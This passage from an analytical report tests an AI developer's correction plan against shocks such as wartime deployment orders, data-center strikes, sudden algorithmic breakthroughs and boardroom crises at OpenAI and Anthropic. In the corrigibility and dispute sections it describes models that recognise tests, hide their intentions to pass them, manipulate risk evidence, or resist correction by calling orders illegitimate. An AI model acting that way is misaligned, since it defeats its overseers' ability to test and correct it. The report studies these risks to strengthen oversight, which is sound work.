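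This shows political pressure turning a test into a performance, and a government racing against an imagined lead. But it is a poor guide to how easily anyone could correct a rushed AI system, because everyone could see that the rocket had failed, it hurt nobody, and the United States put a different satellite into orbit eight weeks later. A flawed model on a secret network could keep causing harm without anyone outside knowing.

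### Signs of a crash programme

In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation, as MeriTalk reported. A year later, Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. But the mission aims to use AI for scientific research, which is a much narrower goal than the commission's.

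Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a Pentagon plan to have a new command for unmanned weapons running by 1 October 2027. Such a command needs a new law, but the memo says that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The memo is about organizing the military's drones and gives no sign that anyone will skip a safety test. But it shows officials planning to meet a deadline with or without Congress, and they might do the same in an AI crash programme.

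One sign of a crash programme in China might be that companies stop publishing their models' weights. American developers' lead over open models would then grow. But outsiders would lose their best evidence of what Chinese developers can do, and a government that can't see how far behind its rival is may assume the rival has caught up.

The publicly known American steps so far fall well short of a crash programme to build AGI, but outsiders would see much the same thing if a secret one were under way.

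### Attacks on data centers

States have already attacked data centers in wartime. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Bahrain sites were still effectively offline six months later. In the Emirates, Amazon could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its three zones. In October, Ukrainian drones knocked several data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex offline, according to *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (Collins, 2026).

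The example company promises to restore its previous model within a day. If it keeps that model's weights at a single site, one strike could destroy both the current service and its replacement. A second copy far away would solve this but would give thieves another target. That risk seems worth taking because the older model is less valuable to thieves. The company would also need enough surviving computers to run it.

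### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists think the threat of such attacks could prevent a race. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project first, with anything from secret tampering to missiles. If each side knows this, neither has much reason to start a crash programme. Hendrycks and Khoja call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the theory that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. MAIM comes from "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper Hendrycks published with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang earlier in 2025.

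If MAIM worked, it would help correction plans, because a government afraid of sabotage might let its developers go more slowly. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it would work, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can almost certainly retaliate. AI, however, improves in small steps, so it is unclear which step should trigger sabotage, and a rival might not see that step. The sabotage could fail, or the victim could rebuild elsewhere. It could also start a nuclear war, which the saboteur might fear more than the other side's AI.

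One of the paper's authors replied in a comment on the essay that states can agree on a clear limit, and gave the example of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people, which would probably take months to pay off and would be visible enough to disrupt. A clear limit helps states decide when to attack but doesn't address the danger of escalation. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* raises the separate problem that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If they keep doubting it, China might see no reason to threaten anyone.

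MAIM also conflicts with good security, because a company that protects its weights well is harder to spy on and to sabotage quietly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. The comment counts stealing weights as arguably a form of MAIM, because it narrows the gap between states, but theft also creates copies that the developer can't correct. Secret tampering would be nearly as bad, since the company might mistake the damage for its own error, spend 8 weeks repairing it, and then be sabotaged again.

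Wildeford and Delaney wrote that people regard missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. The 2026 attacks make that less convincing, and Russia's nuclear weapons didn't deter Ukraine. But the attackers were already at war, and there is no sign that they were trying to stop an AI project. MAIM seems more plausible as a description of what a frightened state might do than as a reliable way to keep the peace, so a developer shouldn't count on it for extra time.

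### When a crisis cuts off chips

Some crises would slow AI development. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and a blockade of Taiwan could stop deliveries to nearly everyone. Existing chips would keep working, but developers couldn't buy more to expand.

In the earlier illustration, effective compute grew ninefold in a year. If computing power stopped growing and only the algorithms improved, effective compute would triple in a year instead. A check at every doubling would then be due about every 33 weeks instead of every 16. A rival that would have needed 25 weeks to catch up would need 50, if effective compute was all that held it back. The example company, which didn't have time for one correction before the crisis, would then have time for four.

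That is close to the best case. Followers need much less computing power than leaders, so many could catch up using chips they already have. China also makes some AI chips, and a Chinese developer with enough of them might hardly slow down. Testing and repairs need chips too. If the company lost half its computers to a shortage or a government order, an 8-week repair could take 16 weeks, and a 50-week lead would allow two corrections instead of four.

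A blockade of Taiwan would cause a chip shortage, but it would probably also frighten governments into developing AI faster. A government could take chips from several companies and give them to one project, which might then have more computing power than any single company had before. AI development as a whole would slow down while the most dangerous project sped up. Whether a chip shortage gives planners extra time therefore depends on who controls the existing chips.

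### An order to deploy in week 6

Suppose a war breaks out and the government orders the example company to put its new model on military networks in week 6. By then the company has finished its four weeks of laboratory tests, and its staff have used the model for two weeks. As in the earlier examples, the model has a serious flaw that vetted partners would find in week 14, after four weeks of use.

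If open models are four months behind, the company still has the 25-week lead and 7 weeks of slack it had before the order. The slack formula shows whether there is time for the remaining stages, but it doesn't account for whether anyone will let the company use that time.

The harm now depends largely on what the armed forces tell the company. The table assumes that the forces find the flaw as quickly as the partners would and keep using the model until they receive a repaired one.

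| What happens after the order | Company learns of the flaw | Repaired model is ready | Weeks of military use with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The armed forces report the flaw | Week 10 | Week 18 | 12 |
| They keep it secret, but partners test the model as planned | Week 14 | Week 22 | 16 |
| They keep it secret, and the government cancels the partner stage | Perhaps never | Unknown | Unknown |

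If the armed forces had kept the previous model installed, they could switch back as soon as they found the flaw and limit the harm to about four weeks. Without the previous model, they might need months to remove the new one, judging by the Pentagon's 180-day period for removing Claude, and waiting for the repair could be quicker. Testing the finished repair before using it, if they insisted on that, might delay them further.

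The company has lost about as much control over the military copies as it would over stolen ones. It can't finish its stages before the model goes into use, withdraw the model or decide when to retrain it. But the armed forces want the model to work and can ask the company for help, which a thief is unlikely to do. If the flaw makes an agent delete backups, they have good reason to report it. They may be less willing to report it if it makes the model too ready to recommend an attack, since some commanders might not consider that a flaw.

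The government may also be right to hurry. If the model is sound and can protect hospitals and power stations from cyberattacks, deploying it 12 weeks early could save lives. But this is a reason to give it to the people who defend those systems, not to end the partner stage or release it to everyone. The company could obey the order and still run its other stages on schedule. In the table, keeping those stages leads to a repair in week 22, while without them there might be no repair at all.

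## Testing the plan against a sudden algorithmic breakthrough

A breakthrough in training methods may make the example company's model far more capable than anyone expected. A thief, a rival or a government can take time or control away from the company, but the model is still roughly the one it planned to build. An unexpected jump in capability breaks the condition that capability rises in steps of predictable size, and it can happen while the weights are secure, the company has a comfortable lead and its managers are willing to stop.

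### How a step grows after approval

Effective compute rises with better algorithms as well as with more computing power. If a company trains a model with the same methods as its last one but four times the computing power, effective compute rises fourfold. If it also adopts a method that gets the same result with half the computing power, effective compute rises eightfold.

Suppose the example company tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute, and its managers approve a training run that is exactly one such step. Before the run starts, a researcher finds a method that gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power, and the team adopts it. The run still uses the same chips for the same time and costs the same, so the managers see no reason to review it again. But it now raises effective compute 40-fold, which is about 2.7 fourfold steps. The company planned a check for only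 one, so it skips about 1.7 checks.

Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a given result in language modeling halved about every eight months, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report. At that rate, a tenfold gain in efficiency equals about 27 months of progress.

| Gain from the new method | Months of average progress | A fourfold step becomes | Checks skipped |
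|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8 | 8× | 0.5 |
| 3× | 13 | 12× | 0.8 |
| 10× | 27 | 40× | 1.7 |
| 46× | 44 | 184× | 2.8 |

A breakthrough can also come after training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe techniques that greatly improve a finished model without the expense of retraining it. The company may already have tested and even released that model. A small team could afford to use some of these techniques on an open model, making it stronger than it was when its developer tested it.

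### How often large gains come

The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed more than 200 test results. The paper's findings are mostly reassuring for staged scaling, because a company chooses how much computing power to use. The paper attributes 60–95% of the improvement in performance to greater computing power and only 5–40% to better algorithms. The big exception is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The paper estimates that adopting it improved performance as much as using 3 to 46 times the computing power would have.

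In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the gains had come from. They replaced modern parts of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much more computing power it then needed to do equally well. Most of the modern parts each cut the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements combined, including those they could judge only from other studies, gave a gain of less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain Ho and colleagues had estimated.

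Much of the difference seems to come from methods that help more as training runs grow. The transformer needed about an eighth as much computing power as the LSTM, an older design, to reach an easy target, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that this advantage reached about 350-fold at 2023 training budgets. They conclude that algorithms improve through long stretches of small refinements, with rare large jumps in between.

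This is a problem for a company that tests a new method in a small pilot. If the pilot showed an eightfold gain and the full run delivered 29-fold, the step would be 3.7 times as large as the company had calculated, which is almost enough to skip one more check.

The evidence for jumps has weaknesses. The largest models in these experiments had about 29 million weights, tiny by today's standards, and the 350-fold figure is an extrapolation. A method that helps more at larger scale also delivers part of its gain gradually, as budgets grow. And separate gains don't simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, they got a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. A company that adopts several small improvements at once should therefore get a smaller jump than multiplying their gains would suggest.

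At least one other large gain has come since the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training would have, although they cost more to run. Epoch AI found a one-off jump in performance with these models, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models, but other curves fitted some of its data about as well as this pattern did.

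If the transformer and reasoning models both count as roughly tenfold gains, there have been two in about 14 years. At that rate, the chance of another in any given 18 weeks is about 5%. Two events are a poor basis for a forecast, but they suggest that a planner should prepare for a tenfold gain even though it would be unusual.

### When AI does the research

The historical rate may already be too low, because AI now does part of the research. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. It is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without much help from AI, and automated research plausibly explains much of the difference.

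On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It had not yet observed the doubling in its current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this filing with two earlier ones. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already happened to it. Benchmark scores rise only after researchers have finished the work behind them, so a company that waits for the scores will react late. Anthropic was right to let expectations count, although outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen.

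The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

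METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Readers also can't see most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. It is therefore reasonable to plan for a doubling, though the measurement behind it is shaky.

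A planner needs to know whether progress jumped once or is still going faster, because after a single jump the old testing interval works again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and was otherwise normal. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely.

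In Anthropic's illustration, growth in a normal year is ninefold, so a check at every fourfold rise would come about every 33 weeks. At double that pace, or 81-fold a year, a check would be due about every 16 weeks. The example plan takes 18 weeks, so the next check would fall due before the company had finished with the current model.

If computing power keeps tripling each year, algorithms must improve three times as fast as usual to double the overall rate of progress. Algorithmic efficiency would have to rise 27-fold in a year instead of threefold, making the combined gain 81-fold, which is two normal years of progress. At that pace, efficiency would rise tenfold in about 36 weeks even without a breakthrough. If breakthroughs also came three times as often, the chance of a sudden tenfold gain in any 18 weeks would rise from about 5% to about 14%.

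*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more labor it would take to speed up algorithmic progress. Research requires computing power for experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, making algorithms improve three times as fast takes about nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If such gains compound, Cotra argues, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

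METR attributes roughly 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers would also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that counting this reduces AI's share to less than half. If Tadepalli is right, whoever controls that computing power can slow the acceleration considerably.

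The threshold is also hard to apply in time. In May, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's February risk report had overlooked the chance of a large speed-up before AI could do all the research by itself. In August, Anthropic publicly put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, most of the researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't. METR published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July, which is long enough for a whole fourfold step at the faster pace.

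### Why ideas leak more easily than weights

Model weights are such large files that a company can make stealing them take weeks by limiting outgoing data, but an algorithmic idea may take only a minute to explain. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that something as important as the central idea of the transformer could leak through a casual conversation at a party.

The report lists 44 ways to get at algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Most come from RAND's earlier study of model weights, but six are new, such as reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder or learning secrets from former employees. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights also exist in code, documents, messages and the memories of everyone who works with them. Several of these weaknesses depend on mistakes by the company's staff,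 so the experts thought that even amateurs could exploit them. Outsiders can also discover some ideas by using the product, which is how they could tell that reasoning models existed.

RAND defines five security levels for ideas, as it does for weights, and the higher ones change how people work. At level 2, a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At level 3, it divides the work into formal compartments with code names and separate confidentiality agreements. At level 5, researchers work in isolated buildings, can't work from home, and may have to live on site. A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its ideas.

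Compartments could also make a correction plan worse. If the training team and the safety testers work in separate compartments, the testers may not know that the method has changed, or that the step they are checking is now ten times larger. The company can avoid this by placing a tester inside every compartment whose work could enlarge a step.

A leak can greatly shorten the company's lead. Suppose open models are 25 weeks behind only because they have less effective compute. If their effective compute grows ninefold a year, a method that gives a tenfold gain is equivalent to about 55 weeks of growth. A company that found such a method and kept it secret would have a lead of about 80 weeks. If everyone else learned the method at once, the lead would fall back to 25 weeks. If only a rival had the method, the rival could overtake the company.

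The 80 weeks are close to the best case, because others may find the same method themselves. A leak may do less damage than the calculation suggests, because a rival needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use an idea, and a method that works best at large scale helps a smaller developer less. But unlike stolen weights, which give the rival one model, a stolen idea can improve every later model it trains.

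### Why corrigibility may not survive the jump

Corrigibility tests show how a model behaves with the abilities it has now. A weak model may accept correction partly because it can't recognize a test or think of a way to resist. Its passing is weak evidence that a model that can do both would also accept correction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last model had an effective compute of 1. Models begin to recognize tests at around 10 and can hide their intentions well at around 30. With normal steps, the company tests models at 4 and 16. The model at 16 recognizes the test but hides its intentions badly, so the testers notice that something is wrong. If a breakthrough takes the company straight from 1 to 40, the first model it tests that can hide its intentions can already hide them well. That model passes the test, but a corrigible model would pass too, so the testers can't tell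 whether theirs is corrigible.

In its policy, Anthropic warns that at the threshold for automated research, AI systems might do much of the research behind risk assessments and be good at deception. It recommends that developers then consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. This gives the example company a reason not to let the new model help write or grade its own tests. The company could use the previous model instead, which is less capable but which it knows much better.

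Corrigibility may well carry over to the stronger model. The training may have worked, and a more capable model may better understand what its developers want. But the earlier tests can't confirm this, so the company would have to test the stronger model to find out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that securing, monitoring and shaping AI systems become much more important if the systems can build their own successors. A model that only pretended to accept correction could then pass its goals on to its successors.

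### What the company can still do

The company can cap the computing power used in each run. After a tenfold gain, it would have to cut the planned run to a tenth of its size to keep the step in effective compute fourfold. A cap on chips alone wouldn't achieve this, because the larger step uses no more chips than the managers approved. The plan should therefore require a new approval whenever a change of method raises the expected effective compute by more than, say, half. A smaller run also gives some protection if the pilot was misleading, because a method that depends on scale will deliver less of its gain in a smaller run. The managers will know that the resulting model is weaker than one the company could have built.

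Alternatively, the company can start the full run and test during training. One tenth of the way through, the model has used as much effective compute as the managers approved for the whole run. At four tenths, it reaches the next fourfold step. The company can pause at both points and run the checks it would otherwise have skipped. If the model is already better than forecast at the first pause, whoever runs the training should have the authority to leave it stopped.

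These tests are imperfect because a partly trained model hasn't had the later training that shapes its behavior. The company could get a better answer by training two smaller models to completion at the same two sizes. Together they would need half as much computing power as the full run. That is a lot, but the company could spare it after a breakthrough that has made training ten times as efficient.

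The company can also finish the model and hold it unused. Customers keep the previous model, so the company has nothing to withdraw. But its own staff must not use the new one either. Brinsa points out that a company can already be using a model to help build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation. If the example company's researchers used the held model, the next breakthrough might arrive before they had finished testing this model. The stored weights also need protection, since they have become much more valuable to a thief.

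Competition limits how long a company will hold a model back. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic supported a pause in AI development only if well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Holding back one model for a few extra weeks is much easier, and a company that has kept its breakthrough secret can do it without losing its lead.

### A tenfold gain in week 8

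Suppose the breakthrough comes after training, in week 8 of the plan. The company has finished its four weeks of laboratory tests, and its staff are using the model. A researcher finds a new way to make the model reason that improves it as much as training with ten times the computing power would. The laboratory tests were run on a weaker system than the one the company now has.

If the company adds the method and keeps its schedule, the stronger model gets no laboratory tests and only two weeks of staff use before vetted partners receive it. If the company restarts the plan, it releases the stronger model in week 26 instead of week 18. Open models would catch up in week 25, one week before that release, if the method leaked at once, but they might need until week 80 if it stayed secret. The company can therefore accept the delay in both cases, as long as the tests find no serious flaw.

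The company could still release the original model in week 18 while the stronger version is tested separately. This is safe only if customers can't add the method themselves. If the breakthrough is a way of prompting the model, or software that anyone can wrap around it, customers who learn about it could turn the original model into the stronger one. In that case, the company should finish testing the original with the method added before it releases either version.

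## Testing the plan against a governance crisis inside the developer

A company can lose its ability to correct a model even when the weights are secure, rivals are far behind and the model is as capable as expected. Every correction option needs someone with the authority to order a stop, staff who can carry out the order, and information that reaches both. A dispute among the company's leaders can remove any of these within days, so a governance crisis counts as an external shock.

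Suppose a newly deployed model fails a safety test. If two people both claim to run the company, the engineers may not know whose order to follow. If the engineers who know how to restore the previous model have resigned, the new one keeps running even if the order to replace it is clear. And if testers are afraid to report the result, or a manager plays it down when passing it on, the person with the power to withdraw the model never learns of a reason to do so.

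### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 a nonprofit board governed all of OpenAI, including the business that sold ChatGPT. Most of its members were independent and owned no shares. The board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor.

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", gave no examples, and named the technology chief, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Altman heard the news on a call that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, had scheduled the evening before. The board told Microsoft, which owned 49% of the business, shortly afterwards. OpenAI's managers learned of it from the public announcement. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit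 that day, as did dozens of employees, including three senior researchers.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch, which gave OpenAI its third chief executive in three days. Microsoft then hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. On Monday, as Fortune (2023) reported, most of the staff signed a letter threatening to join that team unless the board brought both men back and resigned. More than 90% of employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

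The board had the formal authority to give the order, but the staff and Microsoft had the actual authority, because the order would have had little effect without their cooperation. Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave believable by offering them jobs and the computing power to continue their work. If the staff had left, the board would have kept the weights but had almost nobody to run, test or repair the models.

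### A defeated safeguard or a corrected mistake

In an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried says that OpenAI's directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission" when they tried to make the company safer. Altman stayed, but several leading researchers and the directors who cared most about safety left. Fried and Idan Reiter compare this with Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, to protect the ice cream maker's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to end sales in Israel through a local licensee. Unilever overruled them a year later and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there.

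The directors had some grounds for distrusting Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, says that in winter 2022 he told them a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. The director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. If this account is right, the directors, who had the power to stop, had false information about what the safety process had approved. The staff who defeated them had money at stake, since many expected to sell shares soon.

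The staff may instead have corrected a decision that nobody had properly explained to them. In a memo, OpenAI's chief operating officer denied that the dismissal had anything to do with safety and blamed "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". An email published in *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) suggests that Microsoft's technology chief saw it largely as a quarrel between Sutskever and Altman. Boards can be wrong too, and employees who had heard nothing about the safety approvals had little reason to side with this one.

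Both accounts are probably partly right. The directors had better reasons than most employees knew, but they asked for a lot of trust and offered almost no evidence. Also, nobody in 2023 was trying to stop a model. Ordering a four-week hold on one release while testers examine a particular result is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, and employees can accept it without choosing a side. A board is more likely to win a dispute over such a hold, so a correction plan should give it the power to order short delays as well as to dismiss people.

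### OpenAI after the crisis

OpenAI had set up a Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and the company dissolved it when both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The same month, reporters revealed that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize OpenAI. The company dropped the practice, but until then the people who knew most about its problems had a financial reason to keep quiet.

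In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director, and its safety committee can veto decisions about safety. State attorneys general require the Foundation to focus on safety and security, which gives officials outside the company some power over it.

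Fried doubts that this would work better than the old board. Gioino reports that nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and he says that Altman selected the current board. The overseers are therefore mostly the people they oversee, so a single dispute or shared misjudgment could disable both boards. He doesn't expect the directors to do anything drastic soon, but he thinks a structure like this has to work for their successors too.

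### Anthropic's trust and its stock-market listing

Anthropic gives a similar role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust chose one of five directors at first, and by October 2026 it had the right to choose four of seven. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of those four seats had been empty since May and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the board is supposed to oversee, could break a tie. For about five months, the trust's directors therefore held only three of six votes instead of a majority.

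Until the listing, a large enough majority of investors could abolish the trust. Fried considers this a strength, because trustees who can lose their positions will avoid going too far. But trustees who back down whenever investors object are least useful when stopping is expensive. AI Lab Watch had already complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the company hadn't shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

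Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general matters. The trust keeps its own share, which lets it elect and remove most of the directors. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains that ordinary shareholders generally can't change the result of any vote. An investor who opposes a pause therefore can't buy enough shares to cancel it.

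The founders are harder to restrain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that they can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The staff might then decide a clash between the founders and the trust, much as they did at OpenAI, except that they could vote instead of threatening to resign. The founders' share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that.

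It is less clear whether the trust could stop a particular model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says it can halt company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Both may be right, since Anthropic's safety policy requires the trust's agreement to certain risky releases. For everything else, the trustees must act through the directors they choose, which could easily take longer than a release decision.

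Anthropic's duty to the public doesn't settle the matter either. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say the company has wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

### Employees who doubt their own models

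*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations in late November with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models that are hard or even impossible to control in internal tests, and said many employees no longer believe such models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also fear that executives will put profit first, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are.

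The sources are anonymous, and nobody has published a survey of how many colleagues agree with them. But the number of people who took an internal safety dispute to a journalist suggests that some of them don't trust their employer's own channels. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down even at a cost. Six days later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause shows that managers there can still order one, though the timing doesn't establish that the employees caused it.

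Resignations are harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter about the pressure to set aside what matters most. He didn't identify a dangerous model or an ignored test, so an outsider can't tell from the letter whether any particular release was unsafe, though a board could have asked him.

### Whom a corrigible model obeys in a dispute

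The usual definition of corrigibility refers to a system's creators as if they all agreed. Suppose that on the Saturday of OpenAI's crisis, the board had ordered engineers to shut a model down for inspection, while engineers loyal to Altman told the model to keep running. Both groups could reasonably have called themselves its creators.

A model that obeys whoever has the right passwords would obey the engineers, because only they give it instructions. Shareholders and trustees choose directors, directors oversee managers, and managers direct the engineers. The board's legal authority would affect the model only if the engineers respected it.

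The company could instead train the model to obey its lawful leaders. The model would then have to judge a legal dispute on which lawyers disagreed, using messages that might be forged. Worse, a model allowed to reject illegitimate orders could resist any correction by calling the order illegitimate.

The plan would be safer with separate rules for stopping a model and changing it. Any one of several named people could stop the model, but two people who don't report to the same boss would have to agree before anyone could restart it, retrain it or move its weights. In a dispute, either side could stop the model, but neither could give it new goals alone. The computers that host the model should enforce this rule, so that it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. The drawback is that one angry employee could interrupt a service that hospitals rely on. The company can limit the damage if stopping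 the model normally means switching customers back to the previous version.

There is no public sign that anyone fought over access to the models in 2023. People would be more tempted to do so today, because whoever controls the strongest internal model can use it to build the next one.

### What an assessor can check

An outsider can't easily measure trust between colleagues, but several warning signs leave records:

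- Seats on the board or an oversight body have been empty for months, or the same people fill both bodies.
- The safety team has received much less computing power or money than the company promised it.
- Safety staff have left at a much higher rate than other staff over the past six months.
- Managers have released models over testers' objections without writing down their reasons.
- Departing employees must promise not to criticize the company.

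None of these signs proves that a correction plan will fail. People also leave for higher salaries at rivals, and the testers a company overrules may turn out to be wrong. But a company that can't produce these records probably isn't watching for trouble itself.

Written authority to stop a release can survive a crisis if several people hold it and no single event removes them all. In 2023 a board of four held this power, and three of its members were gone within a week. The example company could give this authority to the safety lead, a deputy and a director whom the chief executive can't dismiss. Each should be able to order a delay of, say, four weeks without anyone else's agreement.

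Staff also need a way to report problems to that director without risking their jobs or shares, and people who have left should still be able to use it. Outside auditors, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, help because they keep their own records when a team breaks up. They usually can't stop a release, though, so their warnings have to reach someone who can. Some laws now require parts of this, but a company can set up all of it voluntarily.

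### Half the safety team leaves in week 8

Suppose the example company's safety lead and 10 of its 20 safety staff resign in week 8. By then, the laboratory tests are finished, and the company's staff have used the model for four of their six weeks. As before, the model has a serious flaw that vetted partners would normally reveal after four weeks of use. Suppose also that the remaining half of the team needs twice as long to recognize the flaw in the partners' reports and to repair it. The table's last column uses the 25-week lead that goes with a four-month lag.

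| What happens | Company finds the flaw | Sound model comes out | Weeks behind open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | Week 14 | Week 26 | 1 |
| The company pauses for 4 weeks while trained staff from other teams take over | Week 18 | Week 30 | 5 |
| Half the team keeps to the original schedule | Week 18 | Week 34 | 9 |
| Half the team takes twice as long over every remaining stage | Week 20 | Week 44 | 19 |

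Keeping to the schedule looks better than slowing down, but the team finds the flaw in the week of the public release. If the team needed one more week, every customer would get the flawed model. The four-week pause works best, as long as the company has already trained people in other teams. The assumption that repairs take twice as long may be too pessimistic, since retraining takes the same computer time however many people watch it. It may also be too optimistic if the only person who understood a key test was among those who left.

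The plan also needs to specify who can pause the release now that the safety lead is gone. If only the lead had that power, the remaining staff could find the flaw in week 18 and have nobody to stop the launch. A deputy who already has that power in writing can act the same day.

Before partners get the model in week 10, the company should find out why the 11 people left. If a rival offered them better pay, the test results still stand. If they left because a manager had ignored a bad result, the company should repeat that test before continuing. They may not tell that manager why they left, so an outside auditor should interview them. Two weeks is enough for 11 interviews.

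## Testing chains of shocks with scenario exercises

So far the example company has faced one shock at a time, but one shock can cause another. If a state steals the weights, the company's lead shrinks. Officials who hear about the theft may fear that the thief will pull ahead, so the government takes charge. It wants results quickly, so the company cuts its tests short.

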